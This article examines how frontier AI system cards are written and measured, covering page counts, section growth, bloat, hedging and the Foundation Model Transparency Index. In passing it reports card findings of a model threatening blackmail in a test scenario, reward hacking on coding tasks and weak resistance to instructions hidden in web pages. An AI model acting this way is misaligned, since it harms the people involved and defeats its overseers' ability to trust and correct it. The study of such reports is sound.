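# Measuring length, hedging and specificity in frontier AI system cards

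## System cards and the question of how they are written

A system card is a document that an AI developer publishes with a new model, describing which risks it tested for, what it found, which safeguards it added and why it released the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI use that name, while Google DeepMind publishes similar material in model cards and safety reports. Some of these documents now exceed two hundred pages, and readers have no agreed way to tell whether the newest one is more informative than the last or just longer. A few researchers and some individual readers have tried to find out by measuring the texts. They count pages, check which topics a developer mentions, grade how fully it describes a test, and look at how firmly it states its conclusions.

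### From model card to system card

The term "model card" is older than "system card". *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that anyone who releases a trained machine learning model should publish a record of one to two pages with it. The proposal responded to a failure to document systems' errors before they went into use. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and she and other researchers went on to show that computer vision systems made disproportionate errors on groups such as darker-skinned women. The proposed card therefore centres on test results broken down by group (age, sex, skin type) and by combinations of groups. Its nine sections are model details, intended use, factors that might change performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative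 analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations.

Mitchell and colleagues left the amount of detail to the developer. They expected companies to disclose differently from academic groups, wrote that nobody had to reveal proprietary training techniques, and accepted that describing the training data might be impossible in practice. Their proposal therefore permitted sections with little detail, which makes it harder to infer anything from a lack of detail.

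The term "system card" came from Meta, which used it for a rather different purpose. In February 2022 the company published a prototype card for how Instagram ranks posts in its feed. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) explains that a product usually runs several models together, and that the same image classifier can flag harmful posts in one system and recommend posts in another, so describing the classifier alone leaves out what matters to the user. *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*, by Procope, Cheema and colleagues, defined the card as an overview of the models in a system, with details of each and a walkthrough of one example input. Meta also warned that adding or deleting a single word could invalidate a technical explanation.

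OpenAI's first document of this kind accompanied DALL·E 2, an image generator that the company opened to a limited group in April 2022 (OpenAI, *DALL·E 2 research preview update*, 2022). The document was titled "Risks and Limitations", but its file name was "system-card.md", and the *DALL·E 3 System Card* links to it under that name. In it, OpenAI was fairly blunt about bias. According to Vice's *The AI That Draws What You Type Is Very Racist*, the company's own examples showed the prompt "CEO" producing only white-passing men in business suits. In *System Cards Go Hard*, Tabs Fakier, writing for a company that sells tools for testing language models, calls the document "possibly" the first system card but notes that Meta had used the term earlier. Fakier is right to be cautious, because which card came first depends on whether one counts the name or the kind of document.

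System cards took roughly their present form with GPT-4 in March 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* credits both model cards and system cards as its inspiration in a footnote, and explains that "system" includes measures outside the model, such as usage policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse. More than fifty outside experts probed the model. OpenAI covered a dozen risk areas, from hallucination to weapons, and compared an early version of the model with the one it launched. It called the card "not comprehensive" and its examples "cherry picked". OpenAI was much less forthcoming about how it made the model. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) withholds the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method, citing competition and safety.

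A model card is a document published with an AI model that reports its intended use, test results and limits. A system card is a release document that also covers safeguards, risk tests and the decision to deploy. Developers use the two names inconsistently. The second paragraph of xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) begins "In this model card". In the change log of the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic records correcting "model card" to "system card" on one page, but four days later it calls the Opus 4.5 document a "model card". Researchers who collect these documents have to sort them by content because the titles are unreliable.

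### The forms in use in late 2026

Anthropic issues one long PDF for each major release but publishes some supporting discussion separately. The September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, refers readers to an August Risk Report for the discussion behind Anthropic's view of alignment risk (roughly, the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions).

OpenAI now publishes its system cards as web pages, some with an accompanying PDF. The company's index, *Deployment safety*, lists full cards alongside addenda and dated updates. GPT-6.1 Terra, for instance, has an addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card. The pages also change after publication. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and expanded its discussion of the limits of its alignment tests six days later. Any measurements of the card made before that revision therefore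 describe a different text from the current one.

Google DeepMind describes its model cards as "simple, structured overviews" in *Model cards*, and in *Frontier safety* it directs readers to separate reports for the full results. Those reports follow the company's safety framework, its standing policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds one. In the *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, for example, the company explains how it built the scenarios in which the model might help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, and concedes that its estimates of the resulting harm are "highly uncertain". Microsoft publishes Transparency Notes, which Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprints of Trust*, treat as the functional equivalent of system cards. They warn that the lack of a standard structure will confuse buyers who want to compare products. It also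 makes measurement harder, because the difference in length between a short Google card and a long Anthropic PDF may reflect only where each company files its results.

### Why outsiders measure the wording

Most of the evidence about a frontier model stays inside the company that built it. Outsiders can query the released model, but they rarely see the full set of test prompts, the transcripts, the grading or the versions that the developer tested before launch. Some outside organisations test models before launch, but their findings often reach the public through the developer's own documents. OpenAI said in a report to the OECD that it includes such findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant" (OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*). Much of the evidence available to journalists, customers and legislators therefore comes from the system card.

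At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google promised to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations and to be transparent about its risk assessments. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reported that the company called the documentation for its newest model "forthcoming" on 2 April and had still not published a model card a week later. Some laws now also require such documents.

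A developer has good reasons to inform readers. Customers need to know where a model fails, and documentation seems to attract users. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), a large study of model cards on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, included an experiment on the effect of cards and reports a "moderate effect" on downloads. But the developer is also selling the model, so it has reasons to reassure readers too. OpenAI's material on GPT-6 Astra shows both motives. In *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, a short summary for general readers, OpenAI calls the model "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" than its predecessor. In the change log of the full card, it cautions that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. The two statements are compatible, but someone who reads only the first will get a more favorable impression of the model.

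The wording of a system card can change in important ways that page counts don't measure. In the September 2026 card, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low" and attributes the change to greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

Much of this work is motivated by the obfuscation hypothesis, which comes from accounting research on company reports. Obfuscation is writing that makes unfavourable information harder to find or understand than its content requires. Applied to system cards, the hypothesis is that developers obfuscate results that reflect badly on the model, such as a safety score worse than its predecessor's. Passages about these results would then be longer, vaguer, more hedged or harder to find than passages about equally complex good results. Accounting for complexity is the main difficulty in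 testing this, because bad results are often complicated and an honest writer may need more words and caveats to report them. Evidence for obfuscation therefore has to show a departure from a baseline, which is the length or wording expected if the developer were only reporting the result.

### One result in five rewritings

Words such as "vague" and "thorough" combine several properties of a text. The table separates these properties using an invented case. A developer sends its new model, Model B, 200 requests for help with phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving up passwords). Model B complies with 24. The previous model, Model A, complied with 10, so the result is unfavourable. The first row reports this result plainly, and each later row changes only one property of that report, as far as ordinary prose allows.

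| What changes | The passage |
|---|---|
| Nothing (plain version) | We found that Model B will help write phishing emails. It complied with 24 of 200 requests. Its predecessor, Model A, complied with 10 of 200. |
| Length | What we found in this part of our testing is that Model B will help write phishing emails. Out of a total of 200 requests, the number with which it complied was 24. In the case of its predecessor, which is Model A, the number was 10, again out of a total of 200. |
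| Coverage | We found that Model B will help write fake reviews. It complied with 6 of 200 requests. Its predecessor, Model A, complied with 15 of 200. |
| Depth | Model B complied with 24 of 200 phishing requests; Model A, its predecessor, with 10. Fraud investigators wrote the requests, and two reviewers graded each reply. |
| Hedging | We believe that Model B may help write phishing emails. It complied with 24 of 200 requests. Its predecessor, Model A, complied with 10 of 200. |
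| Specificity | We found that our model will help write phishing emails. It complied with a minority of the requests. An earlier model complied with a smaller minority. |

Every passage has 26 words except the second, which has 54 and contains no further fact. Length is simply the amount of text.

Coverage means whether a document includes anything about a given topic. In the third row, the developer has replaced the phishing test with a flattering one. Each sentence is as clear and exact as those in the original, so only a reader who already had a list of expected topics would notice that phishing is missing.

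Depth is how fully the developer describes a topic it covers, as scored by a reader using a rubric, a fixed list of things that a good description contains. The fourth passage includes who wrote the requests and who judged the replies, which the plain one leaves out. Fitting these details into 26 words required tight wording. In real cards, adding depth nearly always adds length, so a longer card may be either padded or better.

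A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens the writer's commitment to a statement. A simple count of hedges doesn't distinguish misplaced hedges from accurate ones. The two hedges in the fifth passage, "believe" and "may", are misplaced, since a model that complied 24 times plainly does help write phishing emails. But after a preliminary outside evaluation of whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources on its own, OpenAI accurately hedged that the model was "probably not yet capable" of it, because a preliminary test can't support a stronger claim.

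Specificity is the degree to which a statement names things, quantities and conditions that a reader could check. The last passage is true and contains no hedge, but it is not specific, because it would also be true if Model B had complied with 11 requests or with 99.

### The kinds of evidence

Transparency indices give developers points for disclosing particular items, so they mostly measure coverage. The best known is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI*, the index's page on GPT-4, gives OpenAI the point for explaining how it curated its data, based on one section of the system card. Yet OpenAI had expressly declined to describe how it constructed the model's dataset. A developer can earn such a point and still withhold most of what a reader might want to know about the subject.

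Large-scale studies cover many cards but examine each one less closely. *What's documented in AI?* covered about 32,000 model cards, and *MetaGAI* (2026) summarizes that study's finding as wide variation in quality, with sections on evaluation and limitations often missing or incomplete. Cards on Hugging Face come from many kinds of contributors, so the finding provides little direct evidence about the few companies at the frontier. Rubric scoring is closer work, in which a reader grades one developer's account of a test against fixed questions. It takes time, and two graders may disagree.

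Many of the page counts come from individual readers. *GPT-4*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists the GPT-4 system card at 60 pages and adds, after a correction from another user, that OpenAI also reprinted it inside the 98-page technical report. Adding the two figures would count the card twice. A personal blog, kingjinsight, lists the April 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.7 at 232 pages. Anyone with the files can check these counts.

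Qualitative readings can follow an argument from test to conclusion, though they produce no numbers. In *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability*, Samadi (2026) read documents from five developers and asked whether a reader can see how a test result becomes a claim about safety. He praises the GPT-4 card where OpenAI keeps the limits of its evidence in view, but warns that a card can also redirect scrutiny, for instance when tables look more decisive than their methods allow. In a second reading, *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, Samadi argues that where the link between test and claim breaks, even a candid and detailed card leaves the public with a summary of the company's judgement that readers can only partly trace. None of the five properties in the table captures this fault, which concerns the step from one sentence to the next and so far has taken a person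 reading closely to find.

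## Length: what page and word counts show

Length is the easiest property of a system card to measure, but readers still disagree about it. Simon Willison (2025), in *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4*, put Anthropic's card for those two models at 120 pages. A year later, Samadi put it at 124. The last page of the first edition, from May 2025, is numbered 123. Anthropic later reissued the file with corrections and added a one-page change log near the front, which brought the last page number to 124. Samadi's figure therefore fits the later edition, and Willison's looks rounded.

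Four pages hardly affect a trend, but the inserted page shifted everything after it. The passage on blackmail (in a test scenario, the model threatened to expose an engineer's affair) is on page 27 of one edition and page 28 of the other, so a page reference to a system card is only reliable if it names the edition.

### Pages, words and megabytes

A page count depends on layout. The first edition of the Claude 4 system card has roughly 245,000 characters of text, or about 2,000 a page. A page of unbroken prose in the same file holds around 3,000. Tables, headings, figures and white space account for the difference.

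Transcripts of model conversations widen the gap between page count and word count. In one that Willison reproduces, two copies of Claude Opus 4 talk to each other until the text turns into rows of spirals and infinity symbols. Such a passage takes up space on the page and adds almost nothing to the word count, though it may well be the best evidence of how the model behaved.

Word counts avoid the layout problem but have others. A program that extracts the text of the Claude 4 PDF can also pick up the file's bookmarks, and it then counts most headings three times, in the table of contents, the body and the bookmark list. Part of the card's length also comes from covering two models on one template. Anthropic wrote up many of its dangerous-capability tests under standard headings such as "Details", "Rationale" and "Threshold", followed by a separate result for each model. For one set of simulated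 computer networks, the entry for Claude Sonnet 4 is a single sentence explaining that Anthropic did not test the model on them.

File size is the least useful of the three units. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, an archive entry for Anthropic's card of June 2026, lists the PDF at about 26 megabytes and 319 pages, or around 80 kilobytes a page. If those pages hold as much text as those in the Claude 4 card, the words make up about a fortieth of the file. The rest is presumably mostly images and fonts. A system card's file size would mainly reflect its charts, although accounting researchers have used file size to estimate how hard company reports are to read.

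None of these units works well for a document with no fixed boundary. The page count of a printed OpenAI web page depends on the browser's margins and font size. Words are the only unit that works for both web pages and PDFs, and even a word count needs a date, because a card can change after publication. Anthropic's change logs mostly list small corrections, but in December 2025 the company also added a paragraph to the Claude Opus 4.5 card explaining that it still did not train on the model's written reasoning.

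Splitting a disclosure across several documents makes lengths harder to compare than revising it does. For Gemini 3 Pro, Samadi had to read a model card, a report on Google's safety framework and a supplement on methods. Anthropic likewise relies on its August Risk Report in the September 2026 card for Claude Opus 5.5. Moving material into a separate report shortens the card, even though the public loses no information.

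Average length also depends on whether the page total is divided by the number of cards or the number of models. Ask Sage's *Canonical Provider Documentation*, a software vendor's directory of official model documents, lists GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano under the parent GPT-5 card and o4-mini under a card shared with o3. For GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-4.1 Nano, it lists only a launch post and no formal card. An average of pages per card would ignore those two models, and a developer could raise its average by not documenting its small models.

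### The counts from 2022 to 2026

Most available counts come from reviewers who mentioned a card's length in passing. Workroom Productions' *How do LLM Makers Assess their Models?* (2026), an exercise for software testers, contrasts six pages of assessment for Claude 3.5 with more than two hundred for Claude Mythos Preview. dave.engineer's *Surprises hidden in the Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (2025) gives 150 pages for the Opus 4.5 card, and *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (2026) gives 212 for the Opus 4.6 card. The newsletter writer thezvi gives 244 in *Claude Opus 4.8*.

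| Date | Developer and model | Pages | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | OpenAI, DALL·E 2 | none | Markdown file without pages |
| March 2023 | OpenAI, GPT-4 | 60 | LessWrong post *GPT-4* |
| June 2024 | Anthropic, Claude 3.5 | 6 | Workroom Productions; assessment pages only |
| February 2025 | Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | a little over 40 | Inferred: Willison calls the Claude 4 card "nearly three times" as long |
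| May 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 123, later 124 | Anthropic's page numbers |
| September 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 147 | A reader's count by section |
| November 2025 | Google, Gemini 3 Pro | no single count | Three separate files |
| November 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 | 150 | dave.engineer |
| February 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 | 212 | *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* |
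| April 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | over 200 | Workroom Productions |
| April 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | 232 | A reader's count by section |
| May 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8 | 244 | thezvi |
| June 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 319 | Bike4Mind |
| September 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | no fixed count | Web page, revised after six days |
| September 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | not known | Separate Risk Report holds some of the discussion |
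| September 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 | not known | Separate Risk Report holds some of the discussion |
| November 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | not known | Released on 9 November |

Readers have also reported 244 pages for Mythos Preview, the same figure as for Opus 4.8. The two cards may be the same length, or someone may have attributed the number to the wrong model. Checking the files before fitting a trend would catch such an error.

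Between May 2025 and June 2026, Anthropic's longest card grew from 123 pages to 319, a factor of about 2.6. Within the Opus line, the count rose by 62 pages from version 4.5 to 4.6, then by 20, then by 12, which looks like levelling off. But the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published twelve days after the one for Opus 4.8, was 75 pages longer. It describes a more capable model in two configurations, one with stricter safeguards, so some of the extra length may be due to having more to describe.

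The series covers only Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, has also collected page counts, but most of the readers who mention length are writing about Anthropic. OpenAI's web pages and Google's separate files don't provide a comparable series, and the table omits Meta and xAI for lack of published counts. Samadi calls Meta's report on its Muse Spark model the "most expansive" single document among those he read, which include the Claude 4 card. He may mean its scope more than its page count, but Anthropic is probably not the only company writing at this length.

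### Which sections grew

A system card's total length can increase while the part a reader cares about gets shorter. Three of Anthropic's cards are good examples of this, because readers can use their contents lists to count the pages in each section.

| Section | Claude 4, May 2025 | Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Opus 4.7, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front matter and introduction | 10 | 9 | 13 |
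| Safeguards and harmlessness | 8 | 9 | 25 |
| Honesty | no section | 5 | no section |
| Agentic safety | 3 | 7 | 12 |
| Cyber | inside framework tests | 14 | 5 |
| Reward hacking | 13 | 4 | inside alignment |
| Alignment assessment | 30 | 65 | 60 |
| Model welfare | 22 | 9 | 41 |
| Safety-framework evaluations | 37 | 25 | 34 |
| Capabilities | no section | no section | 33 |
| Appendix | no section | no section | 9 |
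| Total | 123 | 147 | 232 |

Reward hacking is cheating on a task, for instance by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Agentic safety concerns models that operate software for a user. The model welfare section is about whether the model itself might have interests that matter.

Alignment takes up 65 of the 147 pages in the Sonnet 4.5 card, or 44 percent, and the safety-framework evaluations take up 25. The alignment subsection on "white-box" tests, which examine the model's internal workings, is 26 pages long, longer than the whole framework section. The Sonnet 4.5 card is 24 pages longer than the Claude 4 card. The alignment section more than doubled in length, while the framework, welfare and reward-hacking sections all shrank.

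The pattern reversed from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.7. The card grew by 85 pages, including 32 more on model welfare and 33 in a new capabilities section covering benchmark scores, while the alignment section shrank by five. The increase in total length therefore does not mean that Anthropic wrote more about whether its model could be trusted.

Page counts by section can also mislead, because developers rename and rearrange sections. Cyber tests took up about seven pages of the framework section in the Claude 4 card but had their own section by September, which explains more than half of the apparent cut to framework evaluations. The Opus 4.7 card puts both reward hacking and hallucinations under alignment. Counting separate honesty and reward-hacking sections as alignment gives the three cards 43, 74 and 60 pages, which makes the drop after Sonnet 4.5 larger. A careful count has to assign each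 passage to a topic by its content rather than its heading. This takes longer, and two people will sometimes disagree on where a passage belongs.

For testing the obfuscation hypothesis, growth by section is much more useful than growth in total length, because developers mostly use benchmark tables to report good results. If a card doubled in length by adding capability results, the bad news would be slightly harder to find even though the passages reporting it were unchanged.

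### Ordinary model cards

Long system cards are very unusual among documents of their kind. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) covers 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and reports the lengths of the 1,247,149 model cards found there. The mean card had about 436 words and the median about 238. In characters, the Claude 4 card is nearly 70 times as long as the mean and almost 120 times as long as the median.

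The mean is far above the median because card lengths are skewed. For five invented cards of 100, 200, 238, 300 and 1,342 words, the median is 238 and the mean is 436, the same as in the real data, and the one long card produces the whole gap. Cards on Hugging Face range from 11 characters to about 2.8 million words. With 1.2 million cards on the site, the longest raises the mean by only about two words, so the gap of nearly 200 words must come from a large number of long cards. The median is the better guide to the length of card a visitor to the site will find.

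Both figures exclude the third of models that have no card. Counting them as zero words would lower the mean to about 292.

Laufer and colleagues also traced how cards change as developers adapt one another's models. Documentation tends to get shorter from a parent model to its descendants, with more templates and automatically generated text. Anthropic's series shows the opposite, which makes Hugging Face a poor baseline for frontier developers. Those developers have no earlier card to rely on when they release a new model, as someone does when uploading a slightly modified copy of a well-known one.

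Popular models tend to have longer cards. In *Learning From the Best*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) started with 2.7 million models and removed recent uploads, small files and anything with fewer than two likes, which left 66,909. They compared the top tenth with the bottom four fifths, once by downloads and once by likes, and left out the models in between to sharpen the contrast. On both measures, the popular models' cards were longer and had more code examples and more links to code and papers. Given one model from each group, a classifier trained on 31 features, including card length, would rank the popular one higher about 86 percent of the time for downloads and 85 percent for likes.

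This is weak evidence that length makes a card better. Well-funded teams may produce both more popular models and longer documentation, and developers have a reason to write more about a model that attracts many users. The length feature also counts only the words in the main text, so a card that explains the model's limitations scores the same as one that spends as many words on installation. Wu and colleagues counted tables, images, lists and blocks of code separately. Doing the same for system cards would show, for example, whether a card had grown by adding prose or charts.

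### Measuring removable text

A more ambitious approach is to ask how much of a document a reader could do without. The accounting researchers Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev proposed such a measure in *Bloated Disclosures*, a study of what companies tell investors. They had a language model summarise each document and defined "bloat" as the share of the text that the summary removes:

bloat = (original length − summary length) ÷ original length

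The previous section gave a padded version of an invented phishing result, at 54 words, and a plain version, at 26. If a language model turned the padded version into the plain one, bloat would be 28 ÷ 54, or 52 percent. If it were given the plain version and could not shorten it, bloat would be zero.

Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev checked whether the removed text was surplus by comparing how well the summaries and the full documents explained stock market reactions. The summaries explained them better, which suggests that the removed text held little of value to investors. System cards have no equivalent of a share price to test against. Language models can shorten nearly any text, so without such a test, a high bloat score shows only that a shorter version can be written.

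The measure would also penalise passages that an outside expert needs in order to check the result. A summary of a system card would probably drop the transcripts, the exact wording of test prompts, the details of who graded the answers and the margins of error. It might entirely leave out the nine-page appendix to the Opus 4.7 card, which gives question-by-question welfare results and describes the software that ran the tests. Most readers would not miss the appendix, but anyone trying to repeat the work would need it.

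The measure would miss charts if it counted only words. It would also miss any result the developer left out, because a summary cannot remove what was never in the card, so a card that omitted its worst finding could score as concise. Text repeated from an earlier card is also hard to detect. thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful differences between the model-training section of the November 2026 card and earlier versions. A regular reader can skip that section, but a language model that sees only the new card cannot tell that it is repeated.

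Bloat might still be useful for comparing similar passages, such as those on good and bad results within one card, if the same model summarised them all under the same instructions. Nobody appears to have tried it on system cards.

### Whether length makes a card harder to use

In his comparison of eight release documents, Samadi writes that "length can create its own opacity." The documents are OpenAI's cards for GPT-4, GPT-4o and o1, Anthropic's for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4, Google DeepMind's model card and framework report for Gemini 3 Pro, and Meta's report on Muse Spark. He finds that the developers tend to compress internal results into scores and labels, tie those labels to a company policy, support them with selected tables and caveats, and then present the release as acceptable under stated conditions.

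His opinion of a report does not depend simply on its length. He praises the 124-page Claude 4 card for showing how uncertainty affected the decision. Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold for help with weapons, so it applied the stricter protections. The Muse Spark report worries him more, because its comprehensiveness can make readers confident before they have understood the limits of the tests. He also criticises brevity. OpenAI's scorecard for GPT-4o gives the model an overall risk of "medium", and a reader may remember the label and forget the method behind it. Google's short card for Gemini 3 Pro, he argues, cannot justify release by itself. He thinks a set of several files may be clearer than one long report if readers get a stable way to navigate them.

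Samadi claims only that length *can* create opacity, and he supports this by close reading. There is also some evidence from practice. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a LessWrong post by a reviewer who works through each new Anthropic card at length, says that at 319 pages you have to "skip over various things". People who read the cards only occasionally presumably skip more.

Errors in long cards can also go uncorrected for months. The first edition of the Claude 4 card gave wrong numbers for a test of how the model handles impossible coding tasks. Anthropic published the right numbers in August 2025, in an addendum for a later model, and corrected the card itself in September, more than three months after release. This is at most weak evidence that length delays corrections, because Anthropic does not explain how the mistake was discovered, and a wrong number could have gone uncorrected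 just as long in a ten-page card.

Other evidence suggests that length does not always hide unfavourable results. The Claude 4 card runs to more than 120 pages, but one blogger, Willison, found such a result over a weekend, within days of the release. It was a table showing that, without added safeguards, the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet resisted malicious instructions hidden in web pages and emails better than Claude Opus 4 did, by 74 percent to 71. Newspapers reported the blackmail tests just as quickly. Both results were lively or easy to read off a table, though, and a dull but important qualification on page 110 would be a harder test of whether readers find what matters.

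How a card is organised affects how many readers see a finding, and page and word counts don't measure this. In the executive summary that opens the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic discloses that the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models it compared on agentic tasks. A reader who stops after two pages still learns that. The same sentence in the middle of a long results section would add as much to the length but reach far fewer people.

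Testing the stronger claim, that longer cards are generally more opaque, would need an experiment. Researchers could prepare two versions of one card with the same findings, one at full length and one cut to a third, then ask readers specific questions about the model and record how long they took and how often they were wrong. Adding a summary to half the copies of each version would separate the effect of length from the effect of poor signposting.

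## Coverage: whether a topic is disclosed at all

A developer can add a hundred pages to a system card and still leave out something that the previous card included. Coverage, which is a yes-or-no property, measures this kind of omission. To score a whole document, someone draws up a list of expected topics, gives each a 1 or a 0, and works out the share of ones:

coverage score = topics disclosed ÷ topics on the list × 100

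A developer that discloses 12 of 30 expected topics scores 40%. A sentence on a topic counts as much as a chapter, and the score depends heavily on who wrote the list of expected topics.

### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index works

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores each company by how many of its 100 indicators the company satisfies. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, like those behind chatbots. Researchers from Stanford and other universities have published the index three times.

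The current list has three groups of indicators. The 34 "upstream" indicators cover what goes into the model, such as training data, labour, computing power and energy. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its capabilities, its risks and how the company releases it. The remaining 36 are "downstream" and cover what happens after release, such as who uses the model and how the company enforces its rules.

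*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives each indicator a name, a short definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a good answer. The indicator on risk evaluation, for instance, requires a developer to test for risks before release and to publish the results at the same time as the model. A developer that published the same results a month later would presumably score nothing on this indicator. Two team members separately score every company on every indicator, then settle disagreements by discussion. In 2025 they disagreed on 138 of the 1,300 scores for 13 companies, or about 11 percent.

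The index gives no half points. Many indicators require more than a bare mention, so the index is somewhat stricter than coverage as defined above. How much stricter depends on the notes, which the team can rewrite between editions.

Companies then see their scores and can object, point to documents the team missed or publish something new. In 2025 this stage raised the average score by 9.7 points, nearly a quarter of the final average. The index therefore partly measures how much effort a company puts into responding to it.

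The index counts disclosures in any official public source, including system cards, technical reports, policies and web pages, so a company that moves a topic from its system card to a web page keeps the point. This avoids the problem that split documents cause for page counts, but it means the index scores the company rather than the card.

### The three editions

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | Who gathered the information |
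|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | The index team |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | The companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40 | 95 | Seven companies; the index team for the other six |

The exact average for 2025 is 40.69, which explains why some accounts give 40 and others 41.

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) said it would adjust its indicators as the field changed, but *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* kept all 100, so a change of criteria can't explain the rise in the average score from 37 to 58. The main change was that companies now had to submit reports, which disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators per company. Some of these disclosures took little effort. For example, several companies earned points by clarifying that they used no human labour to create training data.

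The next edition reversed most of the gain. Meta fell from 60 to 31, and Mistral, a French developer, fell from 55 to 18. IBM rose from 64 to 95, and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, rose from 56 to 72. *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (Stanford HAI, 2025) presents the results as a decline, though it mentions that the criteria had changed.

There appears to be no 2026 edition as of mid-November. In October, the Brazilian magazine Exame still reported the 2025 scores as the latest, in *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). An academic journal published the 2025 paper in 2026, so some citations give the later year for the same scores.

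### Why the fall from 58 to 40 is hard to interpret

Between the last two editions the team changed the questions, the companies and, for some companies, who answered.

Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, while 55 were new and 36 came from modifying, splitting or merging old ones. The team also deliberately made the scoring stricter. Under the old rules, for example, a company earned a point for "any clear, but potentially incomplete, description of multiple capabilities". Wan and colleagues decided that this rewarded useless statements, such as that a language model can generate text. The new rule requires a list of the capabilities that the developer specifically targeted in the later stages of training.

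If a developer published the same material in two years but the scorers used stricter rules in the second, its score would fall.

| Topic | What the developer publishes in both years | Looser rule | Stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | "The model can write code, translate and summarise." | 1 | 0 (no list of the skills it trained for) |
| Repeating a test | A description of the test | 1 | 0 (no code or prompts) |
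| Risk tests | Five results, on release day | 1 | 1 |
| Terms of use | The full text | 1 | 1 |
| Size of training data | Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Score out of 100 | | 80 | 40 |

The score halves even though the developer still discloses everything it did before. Not all of the real changes lower scores, however. The team now asks for only the five largest data sources instead of every source, and it gives a point to a company that lacks some information but names the party that has it. For example, a developer that rents its computers can satisfy the indicator on energy use by naming its cloud provider. Nobody has rescored the 2024 disclosures under the 2025 rules, so it is unknown how many points the average company lost because of the new rules.

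The change in companies is easier to allow for, because nine appear in both editions. Wan and colleagues report enough to calculate both scores for eight of them, whose average fell from about 53 to 47. The ninth, AI21 Labs, lost fewer than ten points, so including it makes little difference. The companies in both editions therefore fell by about 6 points on average, compared with 17 for the overall mean. Most of the remaining drop comes from the change in which companies were included. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5, while the five companies that dropped out must have averaged a little over 60 in 2024 for that year's overall mean to reach 58.

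Six companies appear in all three editions. Their average score rose from 36 in 2023 to about 53, then fell to 43 in 2025. AI21 Labs and Amazon, which both started very low, account for the whole increase in disclosure between 2023 and 2025. The average for Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, whose system cards and model cards are the main concern here, fell from 44.5 to about 38. Anthropic gained 10 points and Google gained 1, while OpenAI lost 13 and Meta lost 23.

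Scores also depend heavily on who writes the report. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Stanford CRFM, 2025) reports that 30 percent of contacted companies took part, down from 74 percent in 2024, when all 14 companies submitted their own reports. For 2025, seven of the 23 companies contacted agreed to take part, so the team wrote reports for six others from public sources. The seven that wrote their own averaged 54, and the other six averaged 25.

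Part of this gap arises because a company writing its own report can include unpublished facts, such as how it organises its staff, that an outsider would never find. But companies that decline to take part may also be more secretive in general. Wan and colleagues checked this with six indicators that require a company to have already made something public, such as a change log or the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 out of 6, and the others 3.5. The second group does seem more secretive, but the difference is much smaller than on the full index, which suggests that writing one's own report adds a lot of points.

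Mistral's fall is therefore difficult to interpret. The company wrote its own report in 2024 but left the 2025 report to the team. Its flagship model also changed, from one whose weights anyone could download to one available only through Mistral's service. Meta's fall is better evidence of reduced disclosure, because Meta wrote its own report both times. Its technical report for Llama 2 listed the kinds of harmful request Meta had considered, but the company published neither a technical report nor such a list for Llama 4.

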